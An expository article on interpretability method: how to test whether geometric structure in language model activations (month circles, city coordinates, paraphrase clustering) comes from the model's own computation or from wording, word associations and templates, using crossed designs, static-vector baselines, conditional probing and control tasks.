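# Model-private geometry in language model activations: telling structure a model builds from structure its input supplies

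## What is measured, and what "absent from the surface" can mean

A language model turns the text it reads into lists of numbers, and researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) lists three patterns these points form in many models: the months of the year lie on a circle, historical years follow a smooth curve, and a linear formula recovers the latitude and longitude of cities.

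A pattern of this kind may come from work the model did on the text, or it may repeat something anyone could have got from the words alone. The difference matters for monitoring, where a developer checks a model's internal vectors for signs of error or deception. Such a monitor needs access to the inside of the network, which is justified only if it detects more than a reader of the text would. The comparison is easy to run, since a baseline of fixed word vectors needs no access to the model, as Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models*.

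### From text to points

Almost all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) introduce as the standard design in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from the ones before it. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* defines a token as "a small string in the fundamental vocabulary of the model". It is often a whole word and sometimes a fragment. Proper names tend to be split. Barenholtz fed roughly 77,000 names of places and historical figures to the open model Pythia-2.8B, and 97% of them took more than one token.

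Processing starts with a lookup. The model holds a table with one vector per token in its vocabulary, and it copies out the vector for each token in the text. These are the token embeddings, and this stage counts as layer 0, because nothing has yet passed from one position to another. Each later layer then does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, so that for position $t$ and layer $\ell$

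$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

The running vector is called the residual stream, a name from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An activation is the value of that vector at one token position after one layer. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 330 activations, counting layer 0. Each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

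Researchers must choose which of the 330 to study. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the activation at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$ (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). For a name or a short prompt, researchers therefore usually choose the last token, where the model has the whole text available. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) pick passages that all end in a full stop and take the activation at the stop. These activations are identical at layer 0, so any difference in a later layer must come from the preceding words.

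### Distances, probes and scores

Two measures of closeness are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\cos(a,b) = a\cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, and it ignores their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a Euclidean distance of 5, but their cosine similarity is 1 because they point in the same direction. The choice of measure can change the result. Haim and McNamee found that in the late layers of three open models, angles track how similar the models' predictions are, while vector lengths carry details of the context that do not affect the prediction.

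A distance matrix records the distance between every pair of texts in a set. With $n$ texts it has $n(n-1)/2$ separate entries, so the twelve months give 66. Below, "geometry" and "arrangement" both refer to this matrix. It records more than which items belong together. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* illustrates this with the days of the week, whose vectors lie on a circle in calendar order. The order is the finding, since we would already expect the seven days to be near one another.

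Any description of the same items gives its own distance matrix, with or without a language model. Here are two for Vienna, Budapest and Vientiane, the capital of Laos. The first counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another, and the second gives the distance on the ground.

| Pair | Letter changes | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna and Vientiane | 4 | about 8,300 |
| Vienna and Budapest | 8 | about 215 |
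| Budapest and Vientiane | 9 | about 8,100 |

Vienna's nearest neighbour is Vientiane by spelling and Budapest by geography. If a model's activations place Vienna next to Budapest, spelling cannot be the reason.

The other main tool is the probe, a simple model that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. A linear probe for latitude multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products, and adds a constant ($\hat{y} = w\cdot h + b$). The researcher fits the weights on some cities and tests the probe on others. A probe and a distance matrix can give different results, because a probe needs only one usable direction among thousands, and that direction may contribute almost nothing to the distances. Running either analysis on features of the text instead of activations gives the text-only baseline.

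For numerical properties, the usual score is R², the fraction of variance explained. Suppose four towns lie at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40. Guessing the mean, 25, for every town gives a total squared error of 500. A probe that predicts 15, 20, 30 and 35 has a total squared error of 50, so its R² is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

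The usual score for yes-or-no properties is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of hits against the rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for anger gives two angry sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two calm sentences 0.6 and 0.1. The angry sentence scores higher in three of the four angry–calm pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

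### Where an arrangement can come from

The simplest source of structure in the input is the text itself. Two prompts from the same template share most of their tokens, and shared tokens have identical vectors at layer 0. The average activations of the two prompts are therefore close together before the model has done any computation. Similar spelling, length or punctuation can have the same effect.

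Word order and repetition inside the prompt are a second source of structure. A word's role depends on its surroundings, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* with "love is blind", where *love* is the subject, and "greed can blind love", where it is the object. A prompt can also repeatedly place certain words side by side, and counting neighbouring words in that prompt then recovers the pattern without a network. The usual check is to shuffle the words. When Haim and McNamee did this to Wikipedia passages, the activations tended to spread over fewer dimensions than for the same passages in order. Word order therefore affects the activations, but shuffling also destroys whatever the model would have worked out from a coherent passage, so the test cannot separate structure supplied by word order from structure the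 model builds.

Then there are fixed word associations: which words tend to occur together in a large corpus. Methods such as GloVe and Word2Vec compress these counts into one static vector per word. The vector is the same in every context, so that, in an example from Barenholtz, *sharp* is as close to *ache* in "a sharp suit" as in "a sharp pain". Crude as they are, such vectors hold a surprising amount of geometry, and Karkada and colleagues show mathematically where the circle of months comes from. Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ occurs and $P_{ij}$ how often words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Word-vector methods in effect learn the leading patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a table whose entries are roughly

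$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

which is positive where two words meet more often than chance would have it. For months, the entry depends almost entirely on the interval between them: March and April stand in the same relation as August and September. A table with that symmetry around a closed cycle has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. Plot each month's value on the slowest cosine against its value on the slowest sine, and the twelve months fall on a circle.

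Karkada and colleagues found the circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia as well as inside a large language model, so it does not require a transformer. When they deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle survived in vectors of moderate size, because many other words also vary in frequency with the seasons. A researcher therefore cannot rule out word associations as the explanation by checking that the words in question never occur together.

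The remaining source is computation over the particular input. Haim and McNamee use prompts of the form "Five months from November is". Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 prompts, and in 132 of them the correct month does not appear in the prompt. When choosing among the twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B answers 95% of the prompts correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%. If the activations at the last token group by answer, so that "Five months from November" is close to "One month from March", the words the prompts share would not predict that grouping.

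Averaged word vectors do not help a linear probe here either. Suppose the months are arranged on a clock face and the probe predicts the answer's horizontal coordinate. From an average of word vectors, a linear probe can only add a contribution from the starting month to a contribution from the interval. But for any fixed starting month, the intervals from one to twelve give each month as the answer once, so the horizontal coordinate averages zero. The same is true for any fixed interval as the starting month varies. Since neither word alone shifts the average coordinate, the best possible R² for an additive formula over the 144 prompts is exactly zero, and predicting the coordinate requires combining the two words non-additively.

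### Why "absent" cannot mean "not in the input"

Once the weights are fixed, an activation is a function of the input, so the same text gives the same vector every time, apart from rounding. Chance enters only later, when the model picks an output token. If an arrangement belonged to the model only when the information in it was missing from the text, no arrangement would qualify.

Pimentel and colleagues turned this into a theorem about BERT, an early transformer. Let $S$ be a sentence and $T$ some property of it, such as the part of speech of one word. Mutual information, $I(T;S)$, measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. By a standard result, processing data never increases mutual information, so BERT's vectors hold at most as much information about $T$ as the sentence does. If different sentences always get different vectors, the sentence can be recovered from its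 vectors, so they also hold at least as much, and the two amounts are equal. By this measure, looking for syntax in the vectors is pointless because the answer is known in advance.

Their assumption that no two sentences share a vector has since held up for current models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, before or after training, different prompts give different last-token activations with probability one. Exceptions have to be deliberately engineered, for example by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm recovers the text from one layer's activations at every position. It tries vocabulary items at the first position until one reproduces the observed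 activation, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, accordingly treats a stored activation as a "functionally lossless record" of what the user typed.

The six letters of "Vienna" don't contain the figure 48 degrees north in any ordinary sense, since the latitude comes from the weights, which training on an enormous corpus has shaped. Mutual information doesn't show the weights' contribution because it is calculated as if an ideal reader already knew which latitude goes with which name, so the name alone is enough. The weights' effect is visible in other measurements, such as the spread of activations across layers, which looked qualitatively different when Haim and McNamee ran the same kind of text through untrained networks.

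Real readers have limits, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure around that fact. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense it carries full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power would break the code, but to an ordinary reader it is noise. So they first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average error that any member of the family can reach:

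$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Usable information is the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ that $X$ brings, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$. It equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, and R², up to a scale factor, when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Deciphering the message increases it, and a transformer layer can too.

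Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this to answer the theorem. They suggest giving every sentence in the language its own serial number. The numbers preserve all the information in the sentences, as BERT's vectors do, but are useless to a simple reader. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing might not be well-founded. The experiments in the earlier paper favour Hewitt and colleagues' view. With the strongest probes Pimentel and colleagues could train, BERT's vectors predicted parts of speech worse than static word vectors did in several of eleven languages, including Turkish and Tamil. This would be impossible for an ideal reader, because BERT's vectors contain the word's identity, but it happened here because the probes had limited training data.

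The practical form of the idea is a subtraction. Write $B$ for a description of the text and $\phi$ for the activations. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on both together and one on $B$ with zeros in place of the activations, and report

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

The difference measures what the activations add to the description. It does not depend on whether they also contain what $B$ already supplies.

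An arrangement is absent from the surface if a stated simple reader with a stated description of the text fails to predict it. "Model-private geometry" is a convenient label for such an arrangement, though not an established term. It is unrelated to the data privacy that Bell studies, and many models may share a geometry that is private in this sense. Whether a geometry is private always depends on the reader and the description. If the reader of the text is powerful enough, nothing is private, because a second copy of the same model would reproduce every activation. An overly powerful probe of the activations can mislead too. Apollo Research warns that a very nonlinear probe can find structure in the data that the model has no way to use.

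### Three claims of rising strength

A researcher who reports that an arrangement "belongs to the model" may mean any of three things.

- Claim A: surface overlap does not predict the geometry. Distances computed from shared words, spelling, length, template and word order fail to match the distances among the activations.
- Claim B: fixed word associations do not predict it either. Static word vectors for the same inputs also fail.
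- Claim C: the model computes the arrangement while reading this input, and uses it to produce its output.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Testing claim A requires comparison only with features of the text, while testing claim B requires comparison with vectors from a corpus. For claim C, a researcher has to show where in the network the arrangement appears, then alter it and check that the output changes. Showing that the model uses the arrangement is not enough, because a model could do calendar arithmetic with a circle of months that it took from word associations.

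City names show how a result can pass A and fail B. Suppose that the activations for Vienna, Budapest and Vientiane put Vienna beside Budapest, with Vientiane far off. This is the opposite of what one would predict from the letter counts, and the names have no word in common, so claim A stands. But the cities' static word vectors also put Vienna beside Budapest, because both names occur in text around many of the same words, such as *Danube* and *Habsburg*, while Vientiane occurs with *Laos* and *Mekong*. That closeness exists before any model reads the names, so claim B fails. With thousands of real place names, the failure is partial. Barenholtz found that averaged static vectors account for about half the variance in the coordinates, and Llama-2 does clearly better. Claim B is therefore usually a matter of degree, and a probe's score on activations means little without the score for static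 vectors.

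## Choosing inputs in which wording and meaning disagree

In most collections of text, sentences with the same meaning share words. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) counted shared words in several sets of sentence pairs. In the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which comes from news articles, paraphrases share more words than other pairs do. On such data, arranging sentences by meaning gives each one nearly the same neighbours as arranging them by wording. To tell the two arrangements apart, a researcher needs texts that have different neighbours in each.

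A crossed design supplies such texts by varying wording and meaning independently. The usual measure of shared wording is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

We use "The dog chased the cat" as the anchor, the sentence we compare all others with. It has four distinct words. Another sentence can be similar to or different from the anchor in wording, and similar or different in meaning, which gives four kinds of comparison.

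| Sentence | Shared / all words | Overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased after the cat | 4/5 | 0.8 | nearly the same |
| The cat chased the dog | 4/4 | 1.0 | different |
| A hound ran after a kitten | 0/9 | 0 | nearly the same |
| Some banks raised their fees | 0/9 | 0 | different |

If wording determines the geometry, the anchor's nearest neighbour is "The cat chased the dog", and the hound sentence is as far from the anchor as the sentence about banks. If meaning determines the geometry, the hound sentence is closer to the anchor than "The cat chased the dog" is.

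Fixed word associations predict a third ordering, in which the reversal is closest to the anchor because the two contain the same words and so have identical averaged static vectors. The hound sentence comes next, because *hound* and *kitten* have vectors close to those of *dog* and *cat*, and the banks come last. A model that places the hound sentence nearer to the anchor than the banks therefore satisfies claim A on these sentences, but word associations could still explain the result.

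A stricter comparison measures whether the hound sentence is closer to the anchor or to the reversal. Any description that ignores word order puts it at the same distance from both, so a difference must come from word order. But a list of static vectors in sentence order would still put the hound sentence closer to the anchor, because both mention the canine first. "A kitten fled from a hound" avoids this problem because it has the word order of the reversal and roughly the meaning of the anchor.

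*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, many made by swapping words, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Classifiers trained on earlier paraphrase data scored below 40% on these pairs. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to 85%, except for models that cannot relate distant words.

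### What each device leaves uncontrolled

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect. If they differ by a single word, such as *inside* for *outside*, that word's own vector can separate the pair without further computation. Swapping roles avoids this problem. In *Before the Choice* (2026), two states lie on a path not taken, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The paired version swaps their roles and keeps the labels and the chosen action the same, so a probe that always gives the same answer is wrong on one of the two versions. A swap can still change how plausible a sentence is. Dogs chase cats more often than cats chase dogs, so a geometry that reflected only plausibility would also separate our example pair.

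Minimal pairs also depend on someone judging that the intended contrast is real. Native speakers often disagree, and human checking is slow, so researchers are tempted to use a language model as the checker. But if that model prefers the same sentences as the models being tested, it will keep the pairs they already get right. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests for this problem on two sets of pairs with individual human judgments.

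Paraphrases do the reverse, keeping the meaning and changing the words, though they usually keep some content words and nearly always keep names. Stories that convey an emotion without naming it apply the same idea to longer texts. Grammar needs separate treatment. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and paired about 2,000 sentences with "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the twin "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They then checked whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have twins that are neighbours in the other. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that nearest neighbours coincide, the score was above 0.7 in every layer when they joined the vectors of the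 last six tokens. On the same measure, paraphrases scored low in early layers and high in the central ones. If all the items on one topic share a sentence pattern, they can therefore cluster because of the pattern alone.

Translation removes more of the shared wording than paraphrase does, though names, numbers and related words such as *cat* and *Katze* remain. It also adds a difference in language, which can make the sentences' activations less similar regardless of their meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats word translations as only approximate counterfactuals. The study kept only words that form a single token in each model's vocabulary, which tends to favour common words.

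A researcher can use invented names to state facts that no corpus contains, such as "Velmar lies north of Tosk". The names have not occurred together before, but the model splits them into fragments that do have associations, and *Velmar* and *Velmont* may share a fragment. To control for this, the researcher can randomly reassign the names across many versions of the prompt, so that each name takes each position equally often. If an arrangement in the activations follows the positions across all the versions, it cannot come from the spelling of the names.

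A fixed template changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence constant. This approach fails if each category has its own template, because the template then identifies the category. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) guarded against a similar problem with topics in *Structured but Silent*, described below. They generated 210 families of requests. Each family shares one scenario, such as managing a calendar, and contains one request for every category under study, so knowing the topic doesn't help in guessing the category.

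Items also need to be matched on length and frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that five of eight models have a few dimensions with extreme values that favour common words as the next token, whatever the context. These dimensions can dominate a Euclidean distance. A researcher can match items on frequency beforehand or repeat the analysis on a narrower set. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) repeated its analysis of word frequency with only single-token words and then with only nouns, and got consistent results both times. Matching controls only for the properties a researcher thinks to match, and each extra condition leaves fewer items.

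### How strongly shared words affect the geometry

Real activations reflect both wording and meaning, so a crossed design is most useful for estimating the size of each effect. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) used this design in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* to study nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two distant meanings, such as *bank*, from a corpus in which people had labelled each word's meaning. They compared sentences that share the word and its meaning, the word only, the meaning only (through a synonym), or neither. They took the vectors from inside the feed-forward step, at the last token of the word being compared.

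Sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning in all nine models. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. To express the balance, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between these two conditions by the difference between the extreme ones:

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{\text{word only}-\text{meaning only}}{\text{both}-\text{neither}}.$$

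Suppose that a shared word adds $w$ to the similarity and a shared meaning adds $m$. The ratio $R_{\text{lex}}$ is then $(w-m)/(w+m)$, so $w/m=(1+R_{\text{lex}})/(1-R_{\text{lex}})$. Llama-2-70B has a ratio of 0.45, so a shared word adds about 2.6 times as much as a shared meaning. In Llama-2-13B the ratio falls from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.25 near the last, which means that $w/m$ falls from about 21 to 1.7.

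These figures probably overstate the effect of wording on whole sentences. Ait Hou and Hwa read the activation at the word, so two sentences that share the word also share the token at that position. The conversion also assumes that the two effects add. Ait Hou and Hwa found departures from additivity of less than 0.04 in every model, but the gap between 0.117 and 0.076 is only 0.041, so the factor of 2.6 is rough.

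Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whole sentences. Each item has an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the anchor's wording but means something different. The model succeeds if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, it would succeed a third of the time.

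The harder items come from SugarCrepe++, a collection of 4,752 sets of image captions. Its predecessor had only one correct caption per image, worded much like the wrong one. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) adds a second correct caption in different words. In one item, the anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake". The distractor, "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake", has an overlap of 1.0 with the anchor, while the paraphrase, "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", has an overlap of 6/11, or 0.55. At layer 0, the averaged vectors of the anchor and distractor are identical, so failure is certain. The model can succeed at a later layer only by using word order.

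The other items come from CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts. Rizwan and colleagues ranked ten unrelated prompts for each anchor by similarity of wording and kept the closest five. With five paraphrases per anchor, that made 25 comparisons for each of 5,000 anchors. These items are a weaker test than they look. In a sample item, the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" shares three of seven words with its paraphrase, "Justin Fleming was native to". It shares only two of eight with the distractor, "Andrew Durante is originally from". Counted over the whole prompt, wording and meaning favour the same neighbour. They disagree at the last token, where anchor and distractor both have *from*. This may be part of the reason why Rizwan and colleagues found last-token vectors consistently worse than averaged ones on CounterFact. (How to choose the reading position is a separate problem.)

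Rizwan and colleagues plot success at every layer of six models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after instruction tuning, and two embedding models trained to place similar texts together, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. In the four Llama and Gemma models, failures occur at all depths. With averaged vectors, success often dips around the middle of the network and recovers in the upper layers, where the instruction-tuned models improve faster. On SugarCrepe++, failures remain common even in the upper layers. The embedding models are almost perfect on CounterFact but perform poorly on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or a relation changes.

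In a related experiment, Rizwan and colleagues tested how often two automatic measures of summary quality favor shared wording over meaning. For each of 500 news articles, they had a language model write a text that reused the article's words without conveying its content, then scored this text and the real summary. BERTScore, which matches each token's vector to its closest counterpart in the other text, rated the meaningless text at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%. BERTScore's token-by-token matching rewards reused words more directly than a distance between whole sentences would, so the 64% is not an estimate for geometry in general.

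Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from the activation at its position. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then rose before falling again near the output. The distractor also won most often in the middle layers. Low token accuracy in a layer therefore does not by itself show that the layer's geometry has moved from wording to meaning, because both signals were weak here. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the text is still recoverable in principle from these layers, so the drop in accuracy reflects only what a linear probe can recover.

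Other results favour meaning more. In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), paraphrased questions had an average word similarity of 0.51 to the original and distractor questions 0.61, yet the paraphrases were closer to the original in the model's hidden space. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the lexicality work, ran a similar comparison and found that distractors were closer than paraphrases less often in early layers after the first. The difficulty of the distractors probably accounts for much of the disagreement. A difference of 0.10 in word similarity is a mild test, while the spoon-and-cupcake item combines complete word overlap with reversed roles. A claim that meaning outweighs wording in some model should therefore come with the overlap scores of both the paraphrases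 and the distractors.

### A test with misleading words

The same approach works for probes. Choo and colleagues tested whether a model's activations show what a request requires before the model starts to answer. They gave each request three yes-or-no labels: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether the request changes something, as a booking does. They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 ordinary ones. Joint accuracy is the share of requests for which all three predicted labels are right, so random guessing would give 12.5%.

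Choo and colleagues then built 220 deceptive requests whose wording suggests a wrong label. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a lookup in a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended labels. They kept the candidates that passed this check and others, and finalized the set before testing any probe.

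| Method | Ordinary requests | Deceptive requests | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% | 33.57 |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% | 44.62 |
| Words and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% | 50.07 |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% | 46.86 |

The bag-of-words classifier uses only counts of words and two-word phrases, so its lower score on the deceptive set confirms that the wording there is misleading. The probe's score also falls, which suggests that part of its 94% on ordinary requests came from cues that usually accompany the right label. But its lead over the bag-of-words classifier doubles, from 10.8 points to 21.8, so the activations also carry information that word counts miss. Probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62% on the deceptive set.

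Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. First, a different model wrote the deceptive requests to a different specification, so they differ from the training data in more than their misleading words. Some of the drop for both the probes and the word counts may therefore come from unfamiliar style. A fully crossed set would pair each deceptive request with one in which the same cue is accurate, such as a question about how many cables are in current stock. Second, the screening made requests that Claude Sonnet 5 could not label correctly less likely to be kept. This may favour probes on language models over word counts, as with the minimal pairs that a language model has checked.

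### Removing directions that carry wording

Some surface properties vary along a particular direction in the activations, and this variation can hide other structure. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for parallelograms in early layers of Gemma-2-2b. If one direction leads from a country to its capital, the step from Austria to Vienna should equal the step from Switzerland to Bern. The steps they measured were usually far from equal, and they varied mainly along a direction that followed the difference in length between the two words' last tokens.

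For example, suppose that being a capital adds 1 to one coordinate and every letter adds 1 to another. Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, so the step from Austria to Vienna is (1, −1). Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland, so the step from Switzerland to Bern is (1, −7). The cosine similarity of the two steps is 8/10, or 0.8. Without the length coordinate, the steps are identical and the similarity is 1.

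Li and colleagues removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. The parallelograms became much clearer. However, the method uses the group labels, and with thousands of dimensions and few word pairs it can separate almost any grouping. The clearer parallelograms are therefore evidence about the model only if they also appear for word pairs that were not used to choose the directions.

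A researcher who has a vector $s$ for the unwanted property can remove it by projection, which subtracts from an activation $x$ its component along $s$:

$$x' = x-\frac{x\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

Acevedo and colleagues did this for grammar, with $s$ as the average activation of other sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech. A probe's best accuracy at identifying the sequence fell from 0.85 to 0.10. The share of sentences whose paraphrase was among the three closest candidates rose from 0.85 to 0.90, so grammar had obscured some of the similarity in meaning. But the same operation made paraphrases less similar on their neighbour-based measure, especially in the central layers. Removing a sentence's grammar can also remove information about who did what to whom.

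The overlap between surface and meaning may be small in other cases. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) estimated the directions along which activations vary when the meaning stays the same, and found that differences between meanings lie mostly outside them. But the number of directions removed can determine the result. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for its synonyms from the average for the word itself, and used the main directions of these differences to represent word identity. Removing 20 of them reduced the advantage of shared words over shared meanings by 37–51%, and removing 50 reversed it. Since 62 difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, the larger removal takes away most of what distinguishes these words from their synonyms, so the reversal is unsurprising. A fair test fixes the number of directions in advance, estimates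 them on separate items, and compares the result with that of removing the same number of directions for unrelated items. Acevedo and colleagues made that last comparison using the grammar of randomly chosen sentences. Accuracy on the sequence fell only to 0.81, and the paraphrase score stayed at 0.85.

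## Checking whether word counts do as well

Crossed designs need specially chosen texts, but researchers often have to use data collected for another purpose. They can still measure how well the words alone explain a result by repeating the analysis with word counts in place of activations. If the counts predict a label as well as the activations do, the probe's score is no evidence that the model built any structure of its own.

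### From words to numbers

A bag of words describes a text by how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in it, ignoring order. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) also gives more weight to rare words. If $n_w$ of the $N$ texts contain the word $w$, its entry for text $d$ is

$$(\text{count of } w \text{ in } d)\times\log_2\frac{N}{n_w}.$$

Software packages vary the formula slightly. Here it is for four requests, two of them unsafe.

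| Request | Label | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|
| How to kill a process | safe | kill 1, process 2 |
| How to kill a neighbour | unsafe | kill 1, neighbour 1 |
| How to paint a fence | safe | paint 2, fence 2 |
| How to poison a neighbour | unsafe | poison 2, neighbour 1 |

*How*, *to* and *a* occur in all four requests, so their weight is log₂(4/4), or 0. *Kill* and *neighbour* occur in two, so their weight is 1. The remaining words have a weight of 2.

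A logistic regression multiplies each word's count by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. A positive weight on *neighbour* and a negative constant are enough to label all four requests correctly, but the same classifier would label "How to thank a neighbour" unsafe. A probe on activations that also got all four right might rely on the same word.

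For a fair comparison, the text classifier should be of the same kind as the probe and use the same labels and the same split between training and test texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It tests four text inputs and uses the best as the baseline: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length.

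In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 identified the emotion in a description with 63.6% accuracy. That is 53.6 points above the 10% expected from guessing, but only 9 points above the 54.6% that TF-IDF reached. A probe on the token embeddings at layer 0 scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF, which makes sense because embeddings carry only the identity of the tokens.

### Crediting the model only with the gain

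Comparing two separate scores can mislead. Suppose a classifier using word counts labels 80 of 100 texts correctly, and one using activations also labels 80 correctly. If both fail on the same 20 texts, the activations add nothing. If they fail on different texts, a classifier using both word counts and activations could get more than 80 right.

Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing deals with this. With TF-IDF as the description of the text, it measures how much better a probe performs with word counts and activations together than with word counts alone.

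A probe can improve little on word counts if the words almost determine the label. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. In one benchmark, OmniCompliance, each case has a field that states the outcome, such as a fine. Removing this field lowered their probe's AUC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the description still revealed the verdict. They judged four of seven public benchmarks to be solvable by a bag of words that ignores the rule. On one of these, DynaBench, word counts scored 0.982 and the probe 0.784.

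An average over several data sets can also hide a gain. Sadhu and colleagues trained on pooled data and tested each time on a data set they had left out. The probe and TF-IDF both averaged 0.728 over eleven data sets. But on OmniCompliance the probe scored 0.783 and TF-IDF 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and TF-IDF 0.865.

### How much a probe can memorise

A probe with thousands of weights can, in effect, learn a table of words and their labels. Shuffling the labels among the training examples does not reveal this, because shuffling breaks the link between words and labels. In *From Encoding to Generation*, shuffling lowered accuracy to 10.6%, about the level of guessing.

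John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. Each word type gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so *dog* might always be labelled a determiner and *of* a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, ran such a control on Llama-3-8B. They first used a network called a sparse autoencoder to convert each activation from layer 30 into a much longer vector with few non-zero entries. Their probe on these vectors predicted real parts of speech with 0.88 accuracy and random labels with 0.54, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

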